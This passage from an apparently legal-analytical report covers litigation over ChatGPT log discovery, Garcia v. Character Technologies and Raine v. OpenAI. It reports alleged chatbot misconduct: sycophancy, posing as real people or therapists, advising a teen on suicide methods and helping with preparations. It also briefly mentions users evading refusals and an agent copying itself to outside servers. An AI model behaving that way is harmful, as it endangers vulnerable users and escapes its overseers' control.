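In a letter the next day, OpenAI (2025) objected that it would have to disregard legal and contractual commitments to hundreds of millions of people. It also argued that a few deleted chats could add little to the billions it already kept. In the *Order* of May 16, Wang responded with the hypothetical case of a user who finds a way to read Times articles through ChatGPT without paying, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete the evidence. If such users delete more than others do, the surviving chats will show less copying than took place.

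Stein upheld the order on June 26, calling it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats for this reason, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). Nobody had yet tested the inference. In *[Proposed] Order re* (2025), OpenAI had proposed drawing five million entries from all of one month's chats and five million from those that users had not deleted, then counting how often each sample mentioned the newspapers or the word "paywall". In October 2025 Wang released OpenAI from preserving newly deleted chats, but it had to keep what it had already set aside.

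### The users who tried to intervene

Two outsiders tried to challenge the preservation order. Jason Bramble filed a motion on behalf of a company, Spark Innovations, and Wang denied it because a corporation must be represented by a lawyer and Bramble was not one. On June 6 Aidan Hunt, a ChatGPT user without a lawyer, asked to intervene, claiming a constitutional interest in privacy and a contractual right to have chats deleted on schedule.

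In *Order*, Wang denied Hunt's motion on June 20. Hunt had not attached a pleading that set out a claim, and the motion was late because the newspapers had raised the deletions in January. OpenAI was already contesting the preservation order and seemed able to do so alone. Privacy was also a "collateral" issue in a copyright case, and Hunt's fear that the plaintiffs would see the chats was speculative because the order only required OpenAI to keep them. In a footnote, Wang rejected Hunt's description of the order as a "nationwide mass surveillance program".

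Hunt was therefore too late to object to the order, since a user would have had to notice a dispute between lawyers in the court files months before the order existed. Hunt was also too early to complain of disclosure, which no judge had yet ordered. Less than five months later, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million chats. They came from conversations OpenAI had kept anyway, not the deleted ones Hunt was worried about, but the people who wrote them had no better chance to object.

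Wang also pointed out that a non-party cannot ask the district judge to overturn a magistrate judge's order, so users had to rely on OpenAI. The company argued at length for their privacy, but it also had its own reason to keep the logs from the plaintiffs, and its interests could diverge from its users' if it wanted to settle. In a 1987 case that also involved the New York Times, the Second Circuit wrote that protecting absent people's privacy "rests heavily upon the shoulders of the trial judge".

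### Twenty million conversations

According to OpenAI's first objection to the production order (OpenAI, 2025), the newspapers proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations in May 2025, then asked the court for 120 million, and finally accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. In October the two sides discovered that they disagreed about what the offer meant. The newspapers wanted all 20 million conversations, while OpenAI intended to search the sample and hand over only the relevant ones.

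The newspapers estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations related to their articles, or about 200 to 1,200 chats in the sample. OpenAI offered to find these by searching for strings of words that also appeared in the articles. It would describe the rest using classifiers, programs that sort conversations by type, so that nobody on the other side would have to read them.

Wang's *Order* of November 7 required OpenAI to hand over the whole sample. She wrote that OpenAI had not explained why users needed more protection than the existing protective order and the removal of identifying details provided. She also cited a case in which another judge had ordered Anthropic to give music publishers five million records. OpenAI replied that Anthropic had volunteered its sample. On December 3 Wang refused to reconsider. She added that chats with no copied material were also relevant, because OpenAI's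 fair-use defence depended partly on how people generally use ChatGPT.

In its updated objection, OpenAI (2025) argued that de-identification removes names and account numbers but leaves the medical details, source code or trading strategies that people typed. It noted that after AOL released the searches of 650,000 anonymised users in 2006, two Times reporters identified one of them. It also complained that Wang had let the Times withhold its own ChatGPT logs, for which it claimed reporters' privilege. The AOL example is good evidence that people can be re-identified, but AOL put its data on the open internet, while these logs would go to lawyers and experts under a court order.

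Stein affirmed Wang's orders on January 5, 2026. OpenAI had relied on a Second Circuit decision that protected wiretapped phone calls. Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI must produce millions of user conversation logs in discovery* explains that Stein found that case different because ChatGPT users had voluntarily given their words to OpenAI. That is true, but few users are likely to have expected a newspaper's lawyers to read what they wrote.

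On March 9 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more sets of logs, one of 78 million and one of 10 million, and found that the company's designated witness, Vinnie Monaco, had not been properly prepared for his deposition, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026). Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that the logs dated from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating protected text.

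Monaco's second deposition led to a more serious accusation. On July 9 the Times, the Daily News and 15 other media organisations asked for sanctions, alleging that OpenAI had spent two years hiding its ability to search its training data and logs. They asked the court to find that the logs showed "substantial and systematic" copying, to bar OpenAI from arguing otherwise, and to tell the jury that OpenAI had deleted billions of logs (The New York Times, 2026). OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" in a statement quoted in Associated Press' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). If the judge grants the request, the court will treat heavy copying as established because of OpenAI's conduct, and the public may never learn how often ChatGPT repeated an article.

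According to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, the case was still awaiting Stein's summary-judgment ruling in early November. By then, OpenAI had added several 2026 rulings to its web page about the lawsuit. Rijo's list of them includes none on sanctions, which suggests that the sanctions motion is undecided, although OpenAI chooses what goes on the page.

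### How protective orders and sealing work

A federal judge can issue a protective order for good cause, and in large commercial cases the parties usually draft it themselves. The side that produces a document marks its level of secrecy. At the strictest common level, only the other side's outside lawyers and approved experts may see the document, which excludes that side's executives. Experts sign a promise to obey the order. Recipients may use the material only for the lawsuit and must normally return or destroy it afterwards. A judge can punish a breach as contempt of court.

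OpenAI's proposed test of deleted chats would have restricted even a table of word counts to outside counsel, who could use it only to compare the two samples. *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* (Belanger, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs may search the 20 million chats but may not copy irrelevant data. An expert who came across a dangerous pattern while looking for news articles could not publish it, or even warn a regulator, without permission from OpenAI or the court.

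Sealing is a separate step with a stricter test. When a party files a document to support a motion, the public has a presumptive right to read it, and the judge needs a specific reason to keep it secret. Most material exchanged in discovery is never filed with the court, so this right does not apply to it, and the public mostly learns what lawyers chose to quote in their filings.

Lawsuits can still make a lot of internal company material public. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Chhabria refused in January 2025 to let Meta black out large parts of a filing, because he thought the company mainly wanted to avoid bad publicity. The unsealed documents included messages in which employees discussed downloading pirated books, and one remarked that doing so on a company laptop did not feel right. Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, revealed a private journal kept by OpenAI's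 president, Greg Brockman. The newspapers and authors suing OpenAI then persuaded Judge Wang to order the company to give them portions of it.

The sanctions motion brought out details of OpenAI's internal monitoring. The plaintiffs allege that, before the Times sued, OpenAI had collected about 78 million anonymised conversations and used them to estimate how far ChatGPT infringed other authors' rights. They also allege that soon after the suit it built a filter to detect and log repeated text, as part of a set of tools called Project Giraffe. *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (Сизов, 2026) reports these details, along with an allegation that OpenAI's December version of the 20-million sample contained so many redactions that the court called it unusable. The details come from one side's account of sworn testimony, so they are weaker evidence than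 the documents themselves. If they are accurate, OpenAI could measure a fault in its product at a scale no outsider could match.

### Discovery as regulation

In *Discovery as Regulation* (2020), Stanford law professor Diego Zambrano argued that discovery helps enforce the law as well as helping two parties reach a fair result. Congress relies on private lawsuits to enforce many American statutes, including much of antitrust, securities and civil-rights law. Agencies that enforce statutes can subpoena documents, and Zambrano reasoned that private plaintiffs need a similar power to do the same job, which discovery gives them. Companies that expect to have to open their files behave differently beforehand, even if nobody has sued them. Zambrano concluded that judges undervalue discovery when they consider only what it costs the parties.

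The chat-log dispute supports part of this argument. Law firms used Wang's orders to advise clients with no connection to the case. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025) warned companies that develop or use AI that they could face broad demands to preserve data. But a company that takes the warning seriously may keep fewer logs, just as it may write fewer test reports. This is a guess about incentives, and some companies will keep detailed logs to protect themselves.

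Zambrano's comparison with an agency is less persuasive for AI safety, because an agency can choose what to investigate. Here, as in the drain case, the claims limit the inquiry, and the newspapers have no reason to count the users who asked how to make a poison. The inquiry would also end if the parties settled.

Private discovery also depends on the other side's candour. In a copyright suit against Meta, the company disclosed only nine magazine issues, spread over 17 years, as training material. The judge said this seemed "rather fanciful", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. Such disputes also take time. The Times case had more than 1,300 docket entries by May 2026 (Wilf-Townsend, 2026, *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI*). The 20 million chats date from December 2022 to November 2024, so even a perfect analysis would describe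 old models.

Some of the burden falls on people outside the case. Willison (2025) quotes a letter in which OpenAI told Wang that courts do not let people who sue Google "dig through the private emails of tens of millions of Gmail users". The comparison leaves out the de-identification and the sampling, but others share OpenAI's concern. Corynne McSherry, the EFF's legal director, called the preservation order a genuine risk to privacy and a worrying precedent for other lawsuits, according to Briefly's *Judge denies creating "mass surveillance program" harming all ChatGPT users*. People who fear that strangers will read their chats may also stop asking a chatbot about suicide or abuse, which would make some of them safer but deprive others of a source of help.

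### What a safety researcher could learn

Laboratory tests can show that a model will give dangerous advice when a tester pushes it, but not how often this happens to ordinary users. A representative sample of 20 million chats should include about 20 examples of a kind of conversation that occurs once in a million chats. A researcher could use the sample to estimate how often ChatGPT encouraged a delusion, how often and by what methods users got past its refusals, and whether a new version made either more common.

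The sample lacks some of the evidence a safety researcher would most want. Anderson Kill's *Special Edition* (2025) explains that the sample excludes temporary, deleted and business chats. Wang describes a hypothetical reader who deletes the evidence, but a more worrying case is someone who asks for help with a weapon and then deletes the conversation. Consumer chats also contain little about loss of control. That evidence is more likely to be in the records of AI agents at work and in a company's internal tests, which a copyright plaintiff has little reason to request.

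Researchers have no ordinary way to get these logs. A researcher working as a plaintiff's expert would have access but not the right to publish. Researchers and journalists can ask a court to unseal a filing, but the raw logs will probably never be filed. Users injured by a chatbot could seek similar logs in their own suits, again under a protective order. A state attorney general or federal agency with investigative powers could demand logs directly from OpenAI, and a legislature could require disclosure by statute.

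OpenAI's offer to use classifiers points to a better method. The company also cited *How People Use ChatGPT*, a study for which it de-identified a million messages that no one on the research team was allowed to read. Outside researchers could submit safety questions in the same way and receive only counts. Someone would still have to read a small sample to check that the classifier recognised suicidal users, for example, and OpenAI would have to agree to questions whose answers might help a future plaintiff.

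## Garcia v. Character Technologies: whether chatbot output is speech and a chatbot is a product

Megan Garcia's case was about whether a chatbot harms the people who talk to it, a question the copyright plaintiffs in New York have little reason to raise. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024, when he was 14. That October, she sued Character Technologies, the maker of the Character.AI app, in federal court in Orlando, Florida.

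The app lets users talk to "Characters", chatbots that imitate fictional people, celebrities or professionals. According to Garcia, Sewell began using it in April 2023 and came to depend on it within months. He talked mostly to Characters from *Game of Thrones*, in conversations that became romantic and sexual, and also to one that called itself a licensed therapist. He withdrew from his family and left his basketball team. His parents took him to a therapist, who did not know about the app. No court tested these allegations against evidence.

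Garcia's main claims were negligence, wrongful death, deceptive trade practices and strict product liability, which requires proof of a defective product but not of carelessness. Her *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (2024) also asked for an injunction. She sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, their former employer.

The defendants moved to dismiss. Judge Anne Conway's May 21 *Order* (Conway, 2025) dismissed Garcia's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and let her other claims continue. The founders had to wait 90 days before arguing again that a Florida court had no jurisdiction over them.

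### Why the speech defence failed at that stage

The First Amendment protects speech from government interference, and courts also apply it when a private plaintiff seeks damages for what someone published. Character Technologies argued in its motion, quoted in the American Enterprise Institute's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, that judges had "consistently applied" the amendment to dismiss such suits against media companies, including suits over suicides. It said Garcia's entire case had to fail because users had a right to receive the Characters' output.

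Conway first decided that a company could rely on its users' rights. She compared Character Technologies to a beer vendor that the Supreme Court had allowed to challenge a law on behalf of the young men the vendor could not serve.

She then asked whether the users were receiving speech at all. The defendants had compared Characters with the computer-controlled people in video games and with users of social media, and the Supreme Court has protected both media. Conway replied that a resemblance was not enough, because the Court had protected games for communicating ideas through plot, dialogue and characters. She wrote that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech".

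Conway relied on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about how social media companies moderate posts. Barrett reasoned that if a company writes an algorithm to remove posts that take a certain position, the algorithm carries out a human choice. But if the company has a language model remove "hateful" posts and leaves it to the model to classify them, a human may not have made the expressive choice. Conway thought Character.AI looked more like the second example, and she was "not prepared to hold" that the app's output is speech.

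Conway held only that the company had not shown enough to end the case before discovery. She did not hold that chatbot output is unprotected, and the company could have made the argument again with evidence. AP (2025) accurately reported that she had rejected the defence "at least for now". NetChoice, a technology trade association, overstated the order by describing it as a ruling that the First Amendment does not protect AI output. Conway also remarked in a footnote that a chatbot is not a person with constitutional rights, but this was dictum because nobody had argued otherwise.

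The two halves of her reasoning are hard to reconcile, because if the right belongs to the listener, it is unclear why the result should depend on whether a human speaker made a choice. The Center for Democracy & Technology and EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025) cites a 1965 case in which the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive foreign communist propaganda by post. In a separate opinion, Justice William Brennan thought it unnecessary to decide whether the foreign government had any right to send it. But people had written the propaganda, so the case does not settle whether a listener's right extends to text that no human composed.

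### When a chatbot is a product

Florida's strict liability law gives examples of products, such as a car, a water heater and a chair, but doesn't define the term. Courts generally refuse to treat ideas, words or images as products, and they disagree about apps. Conway followed a Florida trial court's ruling in *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), in which a person hit by a Lyft driver claimed that the company's app had distracted the driver. The court treated the app as a product because the claim was about how the app worked, not about any idea it conveyed.

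Conway therefore held that Character.AI is a product "so far as Plaintiff's claims arise from defects in the Character A.I. app", but not where they arise from "ideas or expressions within the app". Garcia had complained of both. She objected to the app's design because it did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and made Characters imitate human habits, such as saying "Uhm" and showing dots as if typing. Conway left for later whether any of this was a design defect, and the plaintiffs in *Raine v. OpenAI* have since raised that question.

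The distinction works well for an age check, which would operate the same way whatever a Character writes. It works less well for Garcia's allegation that many Characters insist they are real people, because that claim is both an idea expressed in words and a result of how the company built the model. Conway dealt with the overlap by reasoning that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". Almost any harmful answer would pass that test, because some design choice always made it possible. The *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) from the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, cites a federal judge in Illinois who had rejected a similar argument about video games a month earlier. The judge compared that argument to forbidding authors to end chapters on cliffhangers and calling that a rule about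 chapter headings.

Her ruling on negligence received less attention but may matter more for safety. The defendants argued that they had no duty to prevent a suicide, because Florida imposes one mainly on those with custody of a person, such as a hospital. Conway held that Garcia had adequately alleged a different duty, one that arose because the defendants had released Character.AI to the public and so created a foreseeable risk that they were in a position to control. This duty arises from the decision to deploy a system, whether or not the system is a product. It can protect people who never used the system, but a plaintiff could sue only after someone was hurt.

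### Google's part

Shazeer and De Freitas had developed LaMDA, an early conversational model, at Google, and in 2021 they wanted to release it. Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies, and the two men left to found Character Technologies. Garcia alleged that they had first built the model behind Character.AI while at Google. In May 2023 Google began supplying the company with cloud computing and specialised chips. In August 2024 Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license the company's model and rehired both founders.

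Conway allowed two theories of liability against Google, that it had made a component of a defective product and that it had aided and abetted wrongdoing. Aiding and abetting requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it. She found that Google's own research could show knowledge, because its employees had warned that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to a model's text. To dispute substantial help, Google relied on *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the Supreme Court refused to hold platforms liable for the terrorist group ISIS's use of services open to everyone. Conway distinguished the case because Google had allegedly tailored its services to Character Technologies' needs. NetChoice and Chamber of Progress (2025) objected that the company had only picked tools from a public catalogue, as any business customer does.

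If other judges accept this theory, cloud providers will have a reason to check what their customers are building. Such checks could help with dangerous models as well as harmful companions, since few companies can supply enough computing power to train the largest models. But Google's own safety research was the evidence against it, which gives other companies one more reason to write fewer reports. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that the judge could not consider at that stage whether Google had done anything to correct the problems after 2021. Discovery might have shown that the research made later products safer.

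### Listeners, developers and users

Before the case began, Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson had considered whether the First Amendment protects what AI systems produce. In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), they were inclined to think it does. They agreed that a program has no rights of its own, but argued that its developers may be speaking through it when they train it to answer in certain ways, and that its users have a right to read the answers and use them in their own speech. They thought the users' rights were probably the more important basis for protection. Existing exceptions, such as libel, would still apply.

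Peter Salib (2024) took the opposite view in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, which he wrote with AI safety laws in mind. He argued that when a chatbot answers a question, nobody who has First Amendment rights is communicating. Developers design these systems so that they can produce almost any statement, including many the developers have never considered or would reject. He compared the developer to a parent, whose child's words are not the parent's expression. The answer is not the user's speech either, just as a friend's reply is not the speech of the person who asked the question.

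Both sides have a point about developers, because how much a developer shapes what a chatbot says varies by model and by answer. CDT and EFF describe human choices throughout development, from selecting training data to instructing the people who grade a model's draft answers. If a company instructs its chatbot to promote a political claim, the resulting text is plainly the company's message. A chatbot's message to one boy in the voice of a *Game of Thrones* character is much further from anything an employee decided to say. The argument from users' rights is harder to answer, because a person who asks a chatbot to explain a tax bill loses something if the government censors the reply, whoever its author is.

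FIRE also argued, less convincingly, that AI output must be speech because people are suing for libel over it and only speech can be libellous. A false accusation can ruin a reputation because of what readers take it to mean, even if nobody meant it, and a court can compensate the victim without deciding that the Constitution protects AI output.

### Testing, refusals and shutdown

Whether chatbot output is speech affects how closely judges would examine an AI safety law. If a law burdens protected speech, judges apply strict or intermediate scrutiny. Strict scrutiny requires a compelling goal and the narrowest workable means, and most laws fail it. Intermediate scrutiny requires an important goal and a reasonable fit between the law and that goal. If no protected speech is involved, judges usually apply rational basis review, which almost any sensible law satisfies. Claims about how particular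 safety laws would fare are predictions based on how courts have treated older media.

Either way, courts would probably uphold a duty to test a model for dangerous knowledge before release, because it governs what a company does in its laboratory. The duty becomes open to challenge if the company must then wait for official approval. Developers would call that requirement a prior restraint (censorship before publication), which courts very rarely allow. A duty to publish the test results would raise the separate question of compelled disclosure, as in *xAI v. Bonta*.

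If chatbot output is protected speech, the laws most at risk are those that require a chatbot to refuse certain requests. A ban on instructions for making a pathogen singles out a subject, so strict scrutiny would normally apply. A state could easily show that preventing mass murder is a compelling goal, but it would have more trouble showing that its definition of the banned instructions did not also cover what a vaccine researcher or a student needs to know. A court would be much more likely to strike down a law against "harmful" advice on mental health.

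Protecting output as speech would also protect the refusals that developers choose. CDT and EFF cite OpenAI's rule against giving actionable steps for making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons as an example of editorial judgment. On that view, a developer could resist a law requiring its chatbot to answer every question. If output is not speech, a legislature could easily require refusals about weapons, but it might also require refusals about politics. FIRE asks whether a government could then stop chatbots from criticising officials or mentioning the Tuskegee Airmen, the Black American pilots of the Second World War. Readers could still assert their own rights, but the order gives them little support.

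Whether the speech question affects a shutdown order depends largely on the reason for the order. An order to switch off an agent that is copying itself to outside servers concerns what the system does, so calling its text speech should make little difference. If a state withdrew a companion chatbot because of what it tells teenagers, the state would be objecting to the chatbot's words. A judge who considered those words protected would ask why age checks or parental controls were not enough. The speech question therefore matters less for loss of control than for dangerous information and emotional harm.

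### Who spoke for whom

Safety advocates were involved early in this case. Garcia's lawyers included the Tech Justice Law Project and the Social Media Victims Law Center. The Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that campaigns against harmful technology design, advised them. In *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), the Tech Justice Law Project called the order "truly historic".

Encode, Design It For Us and the Young People's Alliance, three youth organisations, also filed an amicus brief for Garcia before the ruling (Encode, *Youth Advocacy Organizations File Brief in Case of First Impression*, 2025). According to Grigic, in *TLPC Files Amicus Brief in First U.S. Case*, the brief, written by a law clinic at the University of Colorado, argued that language models generate text statistically, without human intent, and that copyright law already denies protection to work no human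 made. It also urged the judge not to decide a new question without facts. She took a similar approach, though she noted only that the brief had been filed and did not discuss it. The brief was about children and companion chatbots, but Encode is also concerned with wider risks and had co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic harm from AI that the governor vetoed in 2024.

Free-speech and technology industry groups filed briefs after the order, when the defendants asked Conway to let them appeal immediately. A defendant normally cannot appeal a refusal to dismiss right away, but a trial judge can permit it when the order involves a debatable legal question that controls the case and an appeal could shorten the case. CDT and EFF filed a joint brief in favour of an appeal, FIRE filed another, and NetChoice and Chamber of Progress filed one for Google and one for Character Technologies.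 CDT and EFF took no position on who should win, and conceded that protecting chatbot output as speech would not rule out liability. FIRE warned that early rulings on new technology tend to become defaults for decades.

Conway refused to accept any outside briefs on the question, calling them unhelpful, according to Mealey's *Judge Won’t Consider Amicus Briefs In Deciding AI Speech Appeal Certification* (2025). A week later she also denied the defendants an immediate appeal. According to MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025), she reasoned that the case would continue even if they won on appeal, and that the appeals court would have to examine Garcia's factual allegations. Both reasons are sound under the ordinary rules, but the denial meant that the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, could consider the speech question only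 after a final judgment.

### The settlement and the bankruptcy

In January 2026, before any final judgment, Garcia, the company, its founders and Google told the court that they had agreed to settle, as did families who had brought similar cases in other states. They did not publish the terms. The order therefore never reached an appeals court, and it does not bind other judges. No jury decided whether the app was defective or what Google knew.

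Lawyers can still cite the order, and Conway's own reasoning shows how such a document can influence later rulings. To support her ruling on products, she quoted a magistrate judge's report in *T.V. v. Grindr*, a suit over a dating app. No district judge had adopted that report, Grindr had objected to it, and the parties had then ended the case by agreement. Conway acknowledged this in a footnote but still relied on the report's reasoning. A judge who wants to let a chatbot case proceed can treat her order in the same way. Its most useful part is probably the distinction between an app's design and its ideas, which a judge can adopt without deciding whether chatbot output is speech. A judge inclined to dismiss such a case can point out that Conway decided very little about speech and that the company relied only on its users' rights, not its own. Advocates have also used the order outside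 court, as Garcia (2025) did in her written testimony to the Senate that September.

On October 12, 2026, Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware under Chapter 11, which lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its debts or its sale. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company owed more than $50 million and blamed high development costs. The lawsuits were probably one cause among several. Disney had offered $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to the company's intellectual property. In December, the company's announcement *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* reported that another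 buyer had bid more than $32 million for the platform, subject to the court's approval.

The bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most lawsuits against the company and makes injured users unsecured creditors, who share whatever is left after secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy are paid. Families whose settlements were paid in full early in the year will most likely keep the money, but those still waiting must join the other creditors. Claimants also have to file by a deadline, which is hard on parents who have not yet connected a child's illness with an app. The buyer may be able to take the platform free of claims for past injuries. The pause does not normally protect other defendants, and Google may now be the only defendant able to pay, so Conway's ruling on Google has become more valuable to plaintiffs.

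A large group of state attorneys general has tried to speak for users in the bankruptcy court, giving notice on October 14 that any sale must deal with safety and privacy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Several of them had begun investigating the company after a 2024 wrongful-death suit involving a 14-year-old boy. They had negotiated with the company over safety terms without reaching agreement, and only Kentucky had sued, in January 2026. Bankruptcy law generally allows a state to continue such a case, but not to collect damages ahead of other creditors.

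The attorneys general wanted any buyer to check ages by more than a user's stated birthday, restrict minors' open-ended chats and remove Characters that pose as doctors or therapists. The company had already ended open-ended chat for users it identified as under 18, but the attorneys general noted that this was voluntary and a buyer could reverse it. An injunction in a final judgment might have bound the buyer too, depending on the terms of the injunction and the sale.

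They also asked that all users be able to delete their data before a sale. The company says it will not transfer the accounts and data of users under 18, though the states believe it misclassified many minors as adults. Deletion would protect people who confided in a chatbot, but it could also destroy conversations that an injured user would need as evidence against Google.

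## Raine v. OpenAI and related suits: what makes a chatbot's design defective

Megan Garcia settled before any court decided whether Character.AI's design was defective. Matthew and Maria Raine have raised the same question about ChatGPT in a California court. Their son Adam began using it for schoolwork in 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025, when he was 16. They sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), they alleged that ChatGPT had advised Adam on methods of suicide and offered to help draft his suicide note.

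### Two tests for a design defect

California's supreme court set out two tests for defective design in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a case about a construction loader, and a plaintiff can win under either. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it did not perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the court limited this test to failures that jurors can judge from everyday experience, such as a parked car catching fire.

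The risk-utility test compares a design's dangers with its benefits. Jurors consider how likely and serious the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible when the company sold the product, how much that design would have cost, and what users would have lost. For example, if a $10 guard on a saw would prevent one $200,000 hand injury for every 10,000 saws sold, it would prevent an average of $20 in injury costs per saw. Leaving it off would be hard to defend unless the guard made the saw much less useful.

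States differ on what each side must prove. In California, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. Whether a safer design was feasible is one of several factors. Many other states follow the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (1998), an influential summary of the law, which requires the plaintiff to identify a reasonable alternative design. Florida's supreme court rejected that requirement in 2015. Juries in different states could therefore properly reach different verdicts on the same evidence about the same chatbot.

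### Continuing a conversation after signs of crisis

In one of the newer California cases, Charbel Habib, a Lebanese engineer, alleges that his 15-year-old son Mathias asked ChatGPT whether he should kill himself, and that the chatbot neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). The suit also alleges that weeks later Mathias asked ChatGPT to help him schedule social media posts to appear after his death, and that it did.

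Under the consumer-expectations test, much depends on how the judge describes the failure. Most parents would say that a homework helper should not help a child prepare for suicide, and a jury needs no expert to agree. OpenAI could describe the same event as a statistical model misreading a long and ambiguous conversation, something few jurors have experience with. A judge who accepted that description would probably confine the jury to the risk-utility test. Consumer expectations also change as more people hear about chatbots failing in a crisis. A company could then argue that nobody expects chatbots to be safe, and so benefit from its own bad reputation.

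The risk-utility test requires a closer look at the alternative design. A chatbot could end the conversation, refuse only the dangerous request, keep talking while urging the user to call a crisis line, or bring in a person. Ending the conversation is the easiest to build but may be the worst option, because someone who has told nobody else about their suicidal thoughts might take it as a rejection. Crisis counsellors are trained to stay on the line. A plaintiff would do better to propose a chatbot that continues the conversation, refuses to discuss methods or help with preparations, and offers to contact someone.

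The Raines have good evidence that such a design was feasible. They alleged that OpenAI's own moderation system had flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. If that is right, OpenAI could already detect these messages and had only to act on them. They also pointed out that OpenAI blocks requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Copyright litigation may therefore have helped create the safer alternative that these families now cite. OpenAI can answer that mistakenly refusing someone who is asking for help does much more harm than mistakenly refusing someone who wants song lyrics.

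### The Raines' case and OpenAI's answer

The Raines blame decisions that OpenAI made before and after it released GPT-4o, the model Adam used, in May 2024. They say the company cut months of planned safety testing to one week to launch before Google announced a rival product. The families behind seven suits filed in November 2025 similarly claimed that OpenAI released the model despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic", in the words of Fortune (2025). A sycophantic model flatters users and agrees with them even when they are wrong.

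The Washington Post had independently reported in July 2024 that OpenAI staff felt pressed to finish the safety tests in a week. OpenAI denied cutting corners. Those tests covered catastrophic dangers, such as help with biological weapons, so more time on them might have revealed nothing about how GPT-4o treated a suicidal teenager after months of conversation. To win on this point, the Raines need to show that OpenAI skipped or shortened a test that would have revealed the fault that hurt Adam.

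In October 2025 the Raines amended their complaint to add OpenAI's written instructions for its models. They say that in 2022 OpenAI instructed ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm. In May 2024 OpenAI told it instead to let users who raised the subject feel heard, point them to help, and not "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 the company took self-harm off its list of prohibited content and asked the model to take care in risky situations. The Raines say Adam's use then rose from a few dozen chats a day to about 300. This is weak evidence that the change caused the increase, since a boy with worsening depression might have talked more to any chatbot. The instructions are better evidence of intent. If the family's account is accurate, ChatGPT kept talking because OpenAI had told it to. OpenAI had a respectable reason for the instruction, but a jury would still have to decide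 whether it was safe without a firm rule against helping with suicide.

In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI said that Adam had misused ChatGPT, because the company's terms bar under-18s from using it without a parent's consent and forbid using it for self-harm. OpenAI also said that he had thought about suicide for years before using ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. The company invoked Section 230, a 1996 statute that protects online services from liability for content provided by others.

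The misuse defence is the weakest of these in California, where a company generally remains liable for misuse it could have foreseen. OpenAI had written instructions for users who talk about suicide, so it foresaw such conversations. The argument about Adam's history is stronger, because the Raines must prove that the design was a substantial factor in his death. The 100 referrals help both sides, since they show that the chatbot recognised the danger but continued the conversation.

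OpenAI hopes to keep the strict-liability claims from reaching a jury by arguing that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product. The ruling in Garcia's case that a chatbot app can be a product does not bind a California judge. If OpenAI wins that argument, the families can still sue for negligence, but they will have to prove that the company was careless, and the two design-defect tests will no longer apply.

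### How the California cases were coordinated

In November 2025, the families in seven other suits asked California's courts to put their cases and the Raines' before one judge (petition and order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, San Francisco Superior Court, 2026). OpenAI supported the request, but Matthew Raine and First County Bank, the executor of the estate of a woman killed by a ChatGPT user, opposed it. On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated twelve cases and paused them all, including discovery motions and challenges to the complaints, until another judge took charge. The Raines had the most to lose from waiting because they had sued first.

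Judge Ethan Schulman is now overseeing the cases. In August he appointed four lead lawyers and a steering committee for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By December there were 33 suits. The question of whether ChatGPT is a product was still unresolved, and the coordination order set no trial date, so a jury is unlikely to hear *Raine* until well into 2027.

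Coordination saves families from repeating the same depositions, but it also means that Judge Schulman's rulings will govern all 33 suits. An appeal would go to the First Appellate District, whose published decisions bind every trial court in California until the state's supreme court or another appellate panel disagrees.

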